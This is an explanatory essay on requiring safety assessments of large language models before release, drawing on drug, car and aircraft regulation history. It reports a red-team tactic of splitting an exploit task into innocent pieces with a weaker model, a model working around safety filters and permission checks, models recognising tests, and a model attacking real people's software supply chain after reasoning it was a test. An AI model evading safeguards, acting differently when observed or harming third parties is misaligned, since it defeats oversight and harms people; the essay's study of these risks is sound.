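# Mandatory safety assessment of large language model products before release, and its regulatory prospects

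## What a safety assessment before release is, and how a law can require one

A pre-deployment safety assessment is a structured test of an AI model or product for dangerous abilities, weak safeguards and harmful behaviour, finished before release. The companies behind the most capable language models already run such assessments, and some publish reports of more than 200 pages. Most of this practice began voluntarily. Since 2023, legislators in several countries have debated whether to require assessments, and whether companies should have to publish the results, allow a government review, or wait for permission to deploy. In this debate, a company "deploys" a model when it makes the model available for use at all, whether to its own staff, to selected customers or to everyone.

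### The model and the product

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time by predicting what should come next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training. During training, the model makes predictions over an enormous body of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to improve them. Further training on examples and graded answers turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line or can yet infer it very reliably from the weights, so people have to run the model to find out what it will do.

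The public uses a product built around the model. The company adds a system prompt (standing instructions that come before every conversation), filters that scan requests and answers and block some of them, tools such as web search or the ability to run code, and a user interface. Any of these can change how the same model behaves.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 measures the difference. A system card is the report a company publishes with a model on its tests and safeguards. The two Claudes have identical weights, but Fable, for general use, carries extra filters in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted organisations. Anthropic's testers sent the model harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and counted the share of answers that gave no help with the harm. With the same weights, that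 share rose from 94.67% through the programming interface with no system prompt to 99.53% on the company's consumer site with the system prompt in place, about an elevenfold drop in failures.

The ranking of models flips as well. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 did worse than its predecessor Claude Opus 5, which scored 96.34%. On the consumer site it did better, since Opus 5 scored 98.54% there. Someone who asks whether the new release is safer than the old one will get opposite answers depending on which thing they test. (And neither figure includes the filters that run in the live product.)

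The difference between a model and a product built on it matters when drafting a law. California's and New York's laws on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) place duties only on the model's developer, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. But a firm that builds a tutoring app on another company's model writes its own system prompt, so Anthropic's score for its consumer site is weak evidence about that app. Products also change after launch. For example, OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users.

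### The steps of an assessment

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a study for the World Internet Conference, distinguishes two activities that run throughout the process. Safety evaluation measures what a system can do, where it is vulnerable and what effects it might have. In red teaming, people actively look for weaknesses in the system and ways to misuse it. Anthropic's card for the 5.1 models shows how a company combines the two.

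A safety assessment begins with a list of risks, which the company writes. The list is part of the company's safety framework, a published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a test shows danger. Anthropic's framework has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such a weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. The framework also covers the automation of research and models that act against their operators' intentions in high-stakes settings.

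A risk missing from an assessment's list may not be tested, so the list matters as much as the testing. CSIS found that current US state bills define catastrophic risk by high thresholds, around 50 to 100 deaths and $1 billion in damage, while the European rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. Harm to individual users falls far below the US thresholds, but Anthropic tests for some of it, including how its model handles conversations about suicide and eating disorders.

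Testers next check the model for dangerous abilities. They often use a "helpful-only" version without the safety training, because a model that refuses to answer looks the same as one that doesn't know. On two long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87; Anthropic counts anything above 0.80 as notable. In a test on flaws in an old version of Firefox, with some of the browser's defences removed, the model built a full working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts.

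Specialists disagreed about how much the model helped with weapons scenarios. On a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert), two chemistry experts rated it level with a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Anthropic ran most of the card's evaluations in-house, but outside firms helped build several of the biology tests, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran its own tests on the automation of AI research.

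Then testers attack the safeguards. Anthropic hired contractors for part of this work. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to make Fable 5.1 reproduce exploits for publicly documented software flaws. Fable alone never produced a working exploit, but in four sessions the contractors obtained one by splitting the task into innocent-looking pieces and using a second, weaker model for the critical parts. Another firm, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker to test the model on 200 harmful or dual-use questions and extracted useful information on two.

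Tests of behaviour examine what the model does when no one is attacking it, or when a rule stands in the way of finishing a task. Anthropic runs an automated audit that puts the model through simulated situations and scores the transcripts. It also monitors its own staff's use of the model before launch. That monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it covered. This evidence is valuable because it comes from real use, but it also means that staff were relying on the model before the assessment was complete, so Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes a separate review before internal deployment.

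The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models by agreement with the companies that develop them. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, it tests them before and after deployment, and developers use its findings to strengthen their safeguards.

The company then reports its findings. Anthropic, for example, publishes a system card with each model and, on a separate schedule, a risk report covering all its models. Outsiders sometimes check the reasoning, on terms the company sets. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed one section of the August report for METR. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers say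 they changed none of their conclusions. They expect the terms to be different in future. A reader who accepts this account could still want reviews that the company cannot veto.

Finally, the company decides whether and how to release the model. Anthropic says outside testers' input contributes to the launch decision but does not settle it. A company can release a model to everyone, add filters first, limit it to vetted customers or withhold it. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, and its system card for that model has a section on how it makes release decisions.

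How far the test results determine the decision is disputed. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complained that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then judges by impression whether a model has crossed a threshold, without stating what score would have counted as crossing it. He thought most of the resulting decisions were good. Anthropic concedes part of his point, writing that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes the lower weapons threshold. It applies the matching protections to Mythos 5.1 as though the model does pass.

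### What a clean test proves

Suppose a tester runs n independent conversations and none of them goes wrong. Let p be the true rate of failure. The chance of a clean run is then (1 − p)^n. To find how bad the product could be and still pass, take the value of p at which a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives an upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence.

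If a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1%. At that rate, 100 million conversations would contain 100,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot show whether it is. Lowering the bound to 100 failures in 100 million conversations would take three million trials without a failure.

If Mythos 5.1 had worked around its restrictions in exactly 0.01% of outputs, to use Anthropic's monitoring figure, a test of 3,000 similar outputs would still have had about a three-in-four chance of finding no cases.

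The formula also applies only when the trials are random draws from the use in question, and red-teaming requests are not. Trajectory Labs' 6,500 requests therefore don't show that at most 3 in 6,500 attacks would succeed, because the next attacker may think of something the contractors missed, and a trick that works once can usually work again.

A bigger assumption is that test conversations resemble real ones. If a model behaves differently when its input looks like a test, the measured failure rate may not apply to real use, and increasing n won't fix that. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, has become common. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the successor to the model above. In AISI's testing, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test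 of whether it behaves as its makers intend) in 96% of cases.

Other figures are lower but count different things. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states. In 43% of its audit transcripts, those readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The 29%, 43% and 96% figures do not show a trend, though the rise from 35% to 43% is a like-for-like comparison.

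A model could suspect every test and still act exactly as it would otherwise, in which case the results would carry over to real use. A regulator would need to know how much the suspicion changes the model's behaviour, and in which direction. The pseudonymous writer cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the Mythos 5.2 system card gives little or no estimate of either. Anthropic's August risk report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more widespread than the company believes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's December findings, that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

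Models also make the opposite mistake of taking the real world for a test. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Mythos 5 attempted to attack the software supply chain of real people uninvolved in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-ran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the setting is simulated. Together with the 96% figure, this means that regulators can still learn a good deal from a failed test, but less than they used to from a passed one.

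The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that testing before release remains necessary but can no longer be the main form of control, and that the emphasis should shift towards staged release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* treats auditing before deployment as one part of oversight, alongside monitoring in use and investigation after incidents. Monitoring after release works best for harms that show up early and can be undone. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh call for testing before deployment, with thresholds fixed in advance, only where the consequences may be widespread and hard to reverse. Monitoring is little help in those cases, and no help once a developer has published the weights for anyone to download.

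### The forms a legal duty can take

A legislature can choose from a range of duties to require some of this by law. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Duty | What the maker must do | What can stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | Make safety plans or test results public | Nothing in the duty itself |
| Notify | Tell an authority about the model before release | Nothing, though the authority has warning |
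| Give access | Let a government body examine the model before release | Nothing; the body can advise but not refuse |
| Test to one's own standard | Assess the model and follow its own safety framework | The maker's own threshold |
| Meet a set standard | Satisfy a requirement that a government has written or adopted | Failure to meet the standard |
| Obtain approval | Wait for an authority's permission | The authority's decision |

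Real laws combine these approaches. CSIS found four measures in all nine of the frameworks it compared: a safety framework, its publication (often with redactions), a risk assessment, and steps to reduce the risks found. These measures mostly require companies to disclose information, with no required result, and to do some testing to their own standards. The frameworks differ on who checks. Illinois requires an outside evaluator, as drafts in California and New York did at some point, but those two states dropped the requirement from their final laws.

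An access duty would require developers to provide the access they now give voluntarily to Britain's AISI and its American counterpart CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests advanced models. Without such a duty, a developer can stop giving access. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, which then tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

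An advantage of letting each company test to its own standard is that the people who know the model best write the test, but they can also change it. Anthropic's August risk report, for example, records updated thresholds for two risks, the automation of AI research and the development of novel weapons. The changes may well be improvements, but a law that only requires a company to follow its own framework would allow them even if they weren't.

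A set standard removes that freedom, and someone then has to choose the threshold. If a rule required models to handle 99% of harmful requests safely, Fable 5.1 would pass on Anthropic's consumer site and fail through the programming interface, so the rule would also have to specify what to test, with which prompts and with which safeguards switched on. Standards can come with self-certification, which lets the maker release a product after declaring that it complies. The authority checks afterwards, and the maker faces penalties if the declaration was false.

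Under an approval regime, also called licensing, a maker needs permission before it can release a product. CSIS recalls that OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful frontier models in 2023. Approval regimes come in two versions, which differ in what happens when the authority does nothing. In one, the maker files its evidence and permission takes effect unless the authority objects by a deadline. In the other, the maker cannot release the product until the authority gives permission. If an agency can review ten models a month but receives thirty applications, twenty models are released unexamined under the first version, while under the second twenty companies have to wait, and they complain to their legislators. US medicines law adopted the first version in 1938 and the second in 1962.

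### Three ideas about when laws arrive

The duty a legislature adopts, if any, depends heavily on when it acts. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma of control. A government could easily change a technology while it is young, but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and change is slow and expensive. One of his cases was lead in petrol, where fuel and engines had developed together around the additive. Collingridge advised relying less on forecasts and preferring decisions that are easy to correct later. For AI, that would seem to favour a light duty that a regulator can tighten, although his own argument implies that tightening it would get harder every year.

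Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines how sudden harm affects a political agenda. He defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or points to greater harm to come, falls on an identifiable place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at virtually the same time. Harm that accumulates case by case is not sudden in this way, however large the total. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents and found that their effects differed a lot, partly because only some had organised groups ready to press for change. Congress had failed for more than a decade to agree on an oil pollution law, but passed one in 1990, the year after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska.

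John Kingdon based *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) on interviews with people in and around US federal health and transport policy. He described three largely independent streams: problems that officials have noticed, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, meaning elections, the public mood and organised interests. A policy window opens briefly when a pressing problem or a political change gives advocates the chance to join the three. Specialists have usually been circulating a proposal for years before a problem helps it become law, and a proposal that has not been worked out when the window opens will probably miss it.

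## Medicines: how US law came to require proof before sale, 1906–1962

Supporters of government approval for AI models often cite medicines as the precedent. An American company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts evidence that it is safe and works. Congress arrived at this rule in three steps, in 1906, 1938 and 1962. The popular account, that the poisoning of patients forced Congress to act, explains one clause of the 1938 Act well but the rest of this history less well.

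### 1906: true labels

The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned interstate trade in drugs that fell below their stated strength or purity, or that carried false labels. It regulated labels but did not require approval before sale, according to *Part I*, a chapter of the FDA's history of the agency. Labels had to give the amounts of eleven dangerous ingredients, including alcohol, heroin and cocaine. Members of Congress had introduced nearly 100 food and drug bills since 1879. Upton Sinclair's novel about the meatpacking industry, *The Jungle*, finally prompted Congress to pass the Act, though *The Long Struggle for the Law*, by the historian James Harvey Young, describes many forces behind it.

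Officials enforced the law after a drug was on sale, by seizing it or prosecuting the seller, and they had to prove their case in court. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the ban on false labels covered claims about what a drug was, but not claims about what it could cure. Congress amended the law the next year to cover claims about cures, but only if they were fraudulent as well as false, so the government had to prove that the seller meant to deceive. The maker of Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed sold as a treatment for diabetes, was acquitted under this rule, even though a diabetic who took Banbar in place of insulin would die.

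The old law had a larger gap. David Cavers, a law professor who had helped to draft its replacement, explains in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that the old law did not ban harmful drugs. The FDA could not stop the distribution of even a lethal product if the product met its own stated standard and had an accurate label.

### The bill that stalled

Senator Royal Copeland of New York introduced that replacement in June 1933. It would have banned drugs that were dangerous when used as the label directed, extended the law to cosmetics, and given the FDA control over advertising. It did not require anyone to test a drug before selling it. The drafters had been told to work within the existing system, in which the FDA policed drugs after they went on sale. Looking back a few months after the Act passed, Cavers thought a general licensing system would have been politically hopeless.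 He also doubted that anyone yet knew how to solve its scientific and administrative problems.

Even without licensing, the bill drew opposition all over the country. Newspapers and magazines feared losing advertising income and mostly ignored the bill. Cavers found that the *New York Times* put it on the front page once in five years, in a report on a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Makers of patent medicines wanted to stop the FDA from seizing a mislabelled product in many places at once. The Federal Trade Commission lobbied to keep its control of advertising. Apple growers, whose fruit carried traces of lead and arsenic from insecticide, wanted judges to be able to overrule the government's limits on poisons.

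The Senate still passed a version of the bill in 1935, and the House passed another in 1936. The bill failed only when the House voted 190 to 70 against a compromise on advertising. The Senate passed it again in March 1937. According to Cavers, there was seldom reason to doubt that some law would pass, and the industry aimed to make it narrow.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide

In autumn 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a valuable new drug against bacterial infections. It dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The company's pharmacist checked the mixture for appearance, flavour and fragrance. Animal tests or a look at the published literature would have shown that the solvent could kill.

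Accounts differ on the number of deaths. Cavers gives at least 73 and perhaps over 90, citing the Secretary of Agriculture's report to the Senate that year. Lehnhard's *A Legislative History of the Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (Congressional Research Service, 1973) gives 107. The FDA's *Part II* says more than 100, many of them children. Cavers's figures are the earliest, from when officials were still tracing cases, so a total slightly above 100 seems likely.

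The FDA recovered almost all that remained of the 240 gallons Massengill had distributed, but it had legal grounds to do so only because the product's label was false. An elixir is by definition a solution in alcohol, and this product contained none. If Massengill had called it a solution, the FDA would have had no power to seize it.

### What the deaths changed in the 1938 Act

Copeland's bill would have fixed the seizure problem, because it banned dangerous drugs. But Cavers concedes that the disaster could well have happened even if Congress had already passed the bill, since Massengill would still have been free to sell the drug before learning that the solvent was dangerous.

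So Copeland wrote a second, short bill during the special session that autumn. It banned the sale of any drug not generally recognised as safe unless the government had notified the maker that it found the drug "not unsafe for use". The Senate passed this approval requirement without debate in May 1938, but the final Act, which President Roosevelt signed on June 25, used the House's version instead.

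The Act reversed the default in Copeland's short bill. A maker had to file an application containing its safety tests, the drug's full composition, its manufacturing methods and the proposed label. The government could refuse the application if the tests were inadequate or failed to show that the drug was safe, or if the factory could not maintain the drug's quality. If the government did nothing for 60 days, the application took effect and sales could begin. Officials who needed longer could extend the period to 180 days from filing. Drugs already on the market were exempt, and the FDA had to prove a new drug unsafe to remove it later.

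The FDA's history credits the public outcry with reshaping the drug provisions and pushing the whole bill through Congress. Lehnhard goes further and is wrong to write that Congress took no action towards a new law until the disaster, as the votes of 1935, 1936 and 1937 show. Congress also does not seem to have rushed in the months after the deaths. In March 1938 it settled the fight over advertising in favour of the Federal Trade Commission, which was the reformers' worst defeat. In June the apple growers got a clause on court review that the Secretary of Agriculture said would make the law worse than the old one, and a conference committee then softened it.

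In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), the political scientists Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin trace the new-drug clause to the deaths, though they argue that the deaths did not make that remedy inevitable. Congress could have blamed one careless firm and raised the penalties, or required a skull and crossbones on certain solvents. But FDA officials and their allies in the women's organisations presented the case as a failure to test before sale, and they had the standing to get that interpretation accepted.

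Nobody can know whether the Act would have passed in 1938 without the elixir, though some law was probably coming. The pending bill, at least, would not have required testing before sale. Copeland drafted that requirement after the deaths, which doesn't fit Kingdon's rule that a proposal must be ready when the policy window opens. But he had a five-year-old bill to attach it to, and Congress had required makers of vaccines and serums to be licensed since 1902.

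### 1962: approval, and proof that a drug works

Under the new clause, each new drug application started a 60-day review period. The FDA's *Part III* counts more than 6,000 applications in the first nine years, or about 13 a week, and 13,000 by 1962.

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee set out to address the high price of medicines. KFF Health News' *Talk About Déjà Vu* recounts that the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, which he chaired, began taking testimony on the issue in late 1959. His bill included price controls and also dealt with misleading claims about what drugs could do, but by the early summer of 1962 his opponents had weakened it badly.

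Then, in July, the *Washington Post* reported that thalidomide had nearly gone on sale in the United States. This sedative, popular in Europe, caused severe limb defects in babies whose mothers took it early in pregnancy. An American firm had applied in 1960 to sell it under the name Kevadon. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, was not satisfied with the safety data. The firm could have started selling the drug if the FDA had not responded, so Kelsey repeatedly told the firm that its application was incomplete, and each resubmission restarted the review period. The firm withdrew its application in March 1962.

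The 1938 law had therefore worked, if only because a stubborn official knew how to use it. Thalidomide still caused harm in the United States because firms could give unapproved drugs to doctors for experimental use, with few controls on how the doctors used them. Lehnhard reports a 1962 FDA survey that found 3,879 women of child-bearing age who had received thalidomide this way, nine of whom had malformed babies. The FDA later identified 17 American cases, and some researchers think there were many more. Worldwide, there were around 10,000 cases.

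The *Drug Amendments of 1962* became law on October 10 without Kefauver's price controls. The law's main achievement was a rule that no one may sell a new drug until an approval is in effect. The government has 180 days to approve an application or offer the maker a hearing, and if it misses the deadline, the drug stays off the market. The maker must also supply "substantial evidence" that the drug works, which the statute defines as adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones, by qualified experts. Other clauses tightened the rules for experimental drugs, required firms to report side effects after launch, and allowed the government to suspend an approval at once if it found an imminent hazard.

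The 1962 controls on experimental drugs were a response to thalidomide, but the requirement to prove effectiveness was not, since thalidomide was quite a good sedative. That requirement came from Kefauver's hearings and the FDA's own list of complaints about the 1938 law, and the thalidomide scare won it the votes to pass. This fits Birkland's idea of a focusing event, in that the scare raised the pressure for a law while groups that were already organised supplied most of its contents.

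### What the 1962 rule cost

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how the 1962 amendments affected the number of new chemical entities, meaning drugs whose active ingredient was new to the market. Using data from 1948 to 1962, he fitted a model that predicted each year's count from the earlier size of the prescription market, then used it to estimate how many such drugs would have appeared after 1962 under the old law. The model predicted roughly 40 a year, while the actual number was about 16.

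He then estimated what the missing drugs would have been worth. He derived a demand curve from sales of earlier new drugs and used it to calculate how much more buyers would have paid than they were charged. He subtracted from this loss the money that patients no longer wasted on useless drugs. That saving was small, he found, because ineffective drugs seemed to make up about the same share of new products before and after the law. He estimated that the net loss was comparable to a tax of 5 to 10% on all prescriptions.

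Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins challenged the valuation in a 1975 comment, arguing that sales measure a drug's benefit only if doctors and patients can tell whether it works, and that Congress had acted because it believed they often couldn't. FDA officials replied that introductions had started to fall before 1962 and that the drop was mostly in minor products, while the number of important new medicines held fairly steady. Treating 1962 as a clean break is also a problem. Lehnhard quotes the FDA's commissioner telling Congress that the agency had weighed effectiveness since 1938 for drugs against grave diseases, because a dangerous drug could be acceptable only if it did some good.

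A better test is to compare the United States with a country that did not pass the law, as Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas did with Britain in 1978. They found that new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in America between the early and late 1960s, and about threefold in Britain, which had tightened its safety checks but did not yet demand proof of effectiveness. The British decline shows that something other than the amendments was also making discovery harder. But the American decline was still much larger, and I know of no argument that fully explains the difference without the law, so I think the law kept some drugs from being developed and delayed others.

 

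Later evidence has undermined Peltzman's estimate of the benefits more than his count of the losses. The amendments also applied to drugs that had entered the market since 1938, and the FDA had them all reviewed. By 1984 that review had covered 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them, about three in ten, ineffective, including some that doctors had been prescribing for decades.

### The case for an FDA for AI

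Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* argues from the deaths of 1937. The AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* argues more generally that approval makes the company responsible for vetting a system before the public is exposed to it. The same institute's *What Can We Learn from the FDA Model for AI Regulation* values the FDA model as much for the information it produces as for the products it blocks. The review of old drugs supports this, because nobody had good evidence about which three in ten were useless until the law demanded trials.

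The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) applies lessons from the FDA's supervision of drugs and medical devices to foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build products on. The FDA requires more testing for riskier and more novel products. It approves the developer's test protocols, can inspect a drug company's data and systems at will, and requires failures to be reported to a central registry. Approving AI developers' test protocols in advance would meet Mowshowitz's complaint that Anthropic does not say beforehand what score would cross a threshold.

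Daniel Carpenter, a longtime scholar of the FDA, is more doubtful. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a required minimum of experiments plus a licence that depends on the results. They conclude that simply copying the FDA's approach would suit frontier AI poorly, and one of their main reasons is that the regulated product is hard to define. Under the 1962 statute, the FDA judges a drug under the conditions of use on its label, and a general-purpose model has no such label.

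Drug law lets doctors prescribe an approved drug for uses the FDA never reviewed. But a 1951 amendment restricts the riskier drugs to patients with a prescription, so a trained person must first approve their use. The nearest equivalent in AI is a release limited to vetted customers, and consumer chatbots have no comparable safeguard.

Measuring a model's risks and benefits is harder still. A drug trial compares an outcome, such as deaths or healed infections, in treated and untreated patients. Regulators could measure everyday harms in a similar way, by counting how often a product gives dangerous answers, but they can't run a trial to see how many people build a biological weapon. Carpenter and Ezell describe the uncertainty about such harms as too deep for anyone to assign reliable probabilities. Testers instead use substitutes such as expert ratings, on which Anthropic's chemists disagreed.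 Benefits are no easier to measure, since AI Now finds no consensus on what efficacy would mean for an AI system. Unlike a pill, whose chemistry is the same in a trial as in a pharmacy, a model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

Carpenter and Ezell also point out that AI risks can spread from one system or user to others, and that many firms help make and adapt a product. Once thousands of people had downloaded a model's weights, no agency could retrieve them the way FDA inspectors could retrieve 240 gallons of elixir.

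Some of these objections have been partly answered since 2024. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that American courts would probably allow an approval regime for model releases even if the First Amendment covers AI software. They think an agency would need a new Act of Congress to run one, and a licensing bill reached Congress in December 2026. Government institutes now test models for dangerous abilities before release, so a regulator would have more testing methods to draw on than when Carpenter and Ezell wrote.

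Speed remains a serious problem, and Mark and Scher warn that agency procedure may be too slow for AI. A 180-day review of Claude Mythos Preview starting in April 2026 would have ended in October, but Anthropic already had Mythos 5 by July. The approved model would have been out of date, much as Peltzman would have predicted, and any safety improvements in its successor would still have been awaiting review.

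An approval regime also needs an agency whose refusals companies and the public will accept. The FDA had handled thousands of applications under the weaker 1938 rule before it gained a full veto, and Kelsey's caution over thalidomide made the agency famous just as Congress was voting. AI regulators are starting with much less. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, noted in October that the US government had not published its framework for reviewing models, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. An agency that works this way has little chance to earn a reputation for sound judgement, because outsiders cannot check its decisions.

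*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes phasing in approval. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment before each one, and eventually, for some runs, wait for permission. US medicines law took 24 years to make a similar change, from a filing that took effect by default to a required approval.

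## Cars, chemicals and aircraft: self-certification, notice and delegated approval

Most of the dangerous products sold in the United States never go through an approval process like the one for medicines. A carmaker needs a government certificate for a new model's emissions, but not for its crash safety. For forty years a chemical company could send the government a notice, wait 90 days and start production. Aircraft makers need approval, but their own employees do much of the checking.

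### Cars: the maker certifies

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 required the federal government to write safety standards for new cars and banned the sale of cars that failed to meet them. Manufacturers certify that their own cars comply. In 1971 a Tennessee firm that built bodies for tow trucks complained that it could find no record of official approval for the position of its lamps. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) replied that it does not approve vehicles.

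The government checks cars after they go on sale. NHTSA's *OVSC Mission* describes how the agency buys new cars from ordinary dealers each year, so that it tests what a customer would get, and sends them to contract laboratories. It publishes the test procedures, and makers can run the same tests first. If a car fails, the maker may inspect the car and the instruments, and NHTSA then investigates and can press for a recall. A maker that refuses to recall the car faces a public hearing and a formal ruling.

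Congress had reason to act long before 1966. Motor accidents killed 1.5 million Americans between 1900 and 1964 and another 49,000 in 1965, according to the Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* (2022). But the deaths came a few at a time and all over the country, so they lacked the sudden shock of a focusing event, and the industry blamed drivers and roads. Ford marketed a car on its safety features in 1956, but it sold poorly, and the industry dropped the word "safety" from its sales pitches, according to Weingroff's *A Moment in Time* (2021).

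Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in November 1965. He argued that people are hurt in a second collision, when they hit the inside of the car, and that designers could make this collision less harmful no matter who caused the crash. He also criticized the Corvair, a General Motors model that he considered prone to skid and roll over. The book sold steadily but not spectacularly.

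Shortly before Nader's book came out, General Motors hired a lawyer, who hired private detectives to find something that would discredit him. They asked people who knew him why he wasn't married. In February 1966, the day after Nader testified to Senator Abraham Ribicoff's subcommittee, two men followed him into a Senate building and a guard noticed them. Weingroff recounts that the subcommittee's staff director told Ribicoff, "I think a strong auto safety bill has been passed." On March 22 the company's president apologised at a nationally televised hearing, and the book became a bestseller. The Senate passed the bill in June by 76 votes to 0. The House approved the final version by 365 to 0, and President Johnson signed it on September 9.

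The scandal strengthened a law that was already in progress. Ribicoff had been holding hearings for a year, Nader and others had been circulating the main ideas since 1959, and Johnson had sent Congress his own proposals on March 2. Both chambers then toughened those proposals. The trade paper *Automotive News* attributed the House's changes partly to a fear of looking as if it had sold out to the industry. Even with 49,000 deaths a year, being seen to help carmakers had not been politically risky until the scandal embarrassed the company.

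### What the car standards achieved

NHTSA's *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) combines estimates of how well each vehicle safety device works with yearly crash records, and estimates that the devices saved more than 860,000 lives from 1968 to 2019. It attributes 552,174 of these, or 64%, to the federal standards (FMVSS) and the rest to devices that makers fitted voluntarily. The agency's press release, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, credits the standards with all 860,000. The lower figure is the better measure of the standards' effect, though it depends on assumptions about what makers would have done without them.

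In 1968 the standards accounted for 143 of the 812 lives saved, because most of the benefit came from equipment that many cars already had. By 2019 they accounted for 27,723 of 40,099, because NHTSA had begun to require new devices much earlier in their adoption. A law that starts by writing down good existing practice can therefore become demanding later, if the agency keeps revising it.

Seat belts show that safeguards that depend on the user can go largely unused. Carmakers fitted belts throughout the period, but fewer than 15% of people wore them in 1983. Use passed 80% by 2007, after states made wearing them compulsory, and this increase accounts for much of the growth in lives saved.

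The safety equipment cost about $1 trillion over the 52 years and saved $3.7 trillion in medical bills, lost work, damage and similar costs, without counting the value of the lives saved. Sam Peltzman, the economist who had estimated the costs of the 1962 drug law, argued in 1975 that drivers in safer cars took more risks, which cancelled out the safety gain. Most later research has found that riskier driving offsets much less of the gain, but an estimate built up from the performance of each device would miss at least some of that offset.

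The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) requires a national authority to certify that a type of vehicle meets the rules before the maker can put it on the market. Road deaths since 2013 have fallen 16% in the EU and risen 25% in the United States, according to a campaign group's letter that WardsAuto quotes. These figures are weak evidence of the effect of approval, because the two sides also require different equipment. For example, automatic emergency braking was compulsory in Europe but not in the United States when Euronews (2025) compared them.

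Prior approval also failed to stop Volkswagen from selling diesel cars with software that recognised a laboratory emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only while the test lasted. The cars had European type approval and American emissions certificates. In the United States, emissions require a government decision before sale, although crash safety does not. Researchers found the excess pollution in 2014 by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. The EU's 2018 regulation added checks on vehicles already in use, according to the German industry body's page *Type approval for vehicles*.

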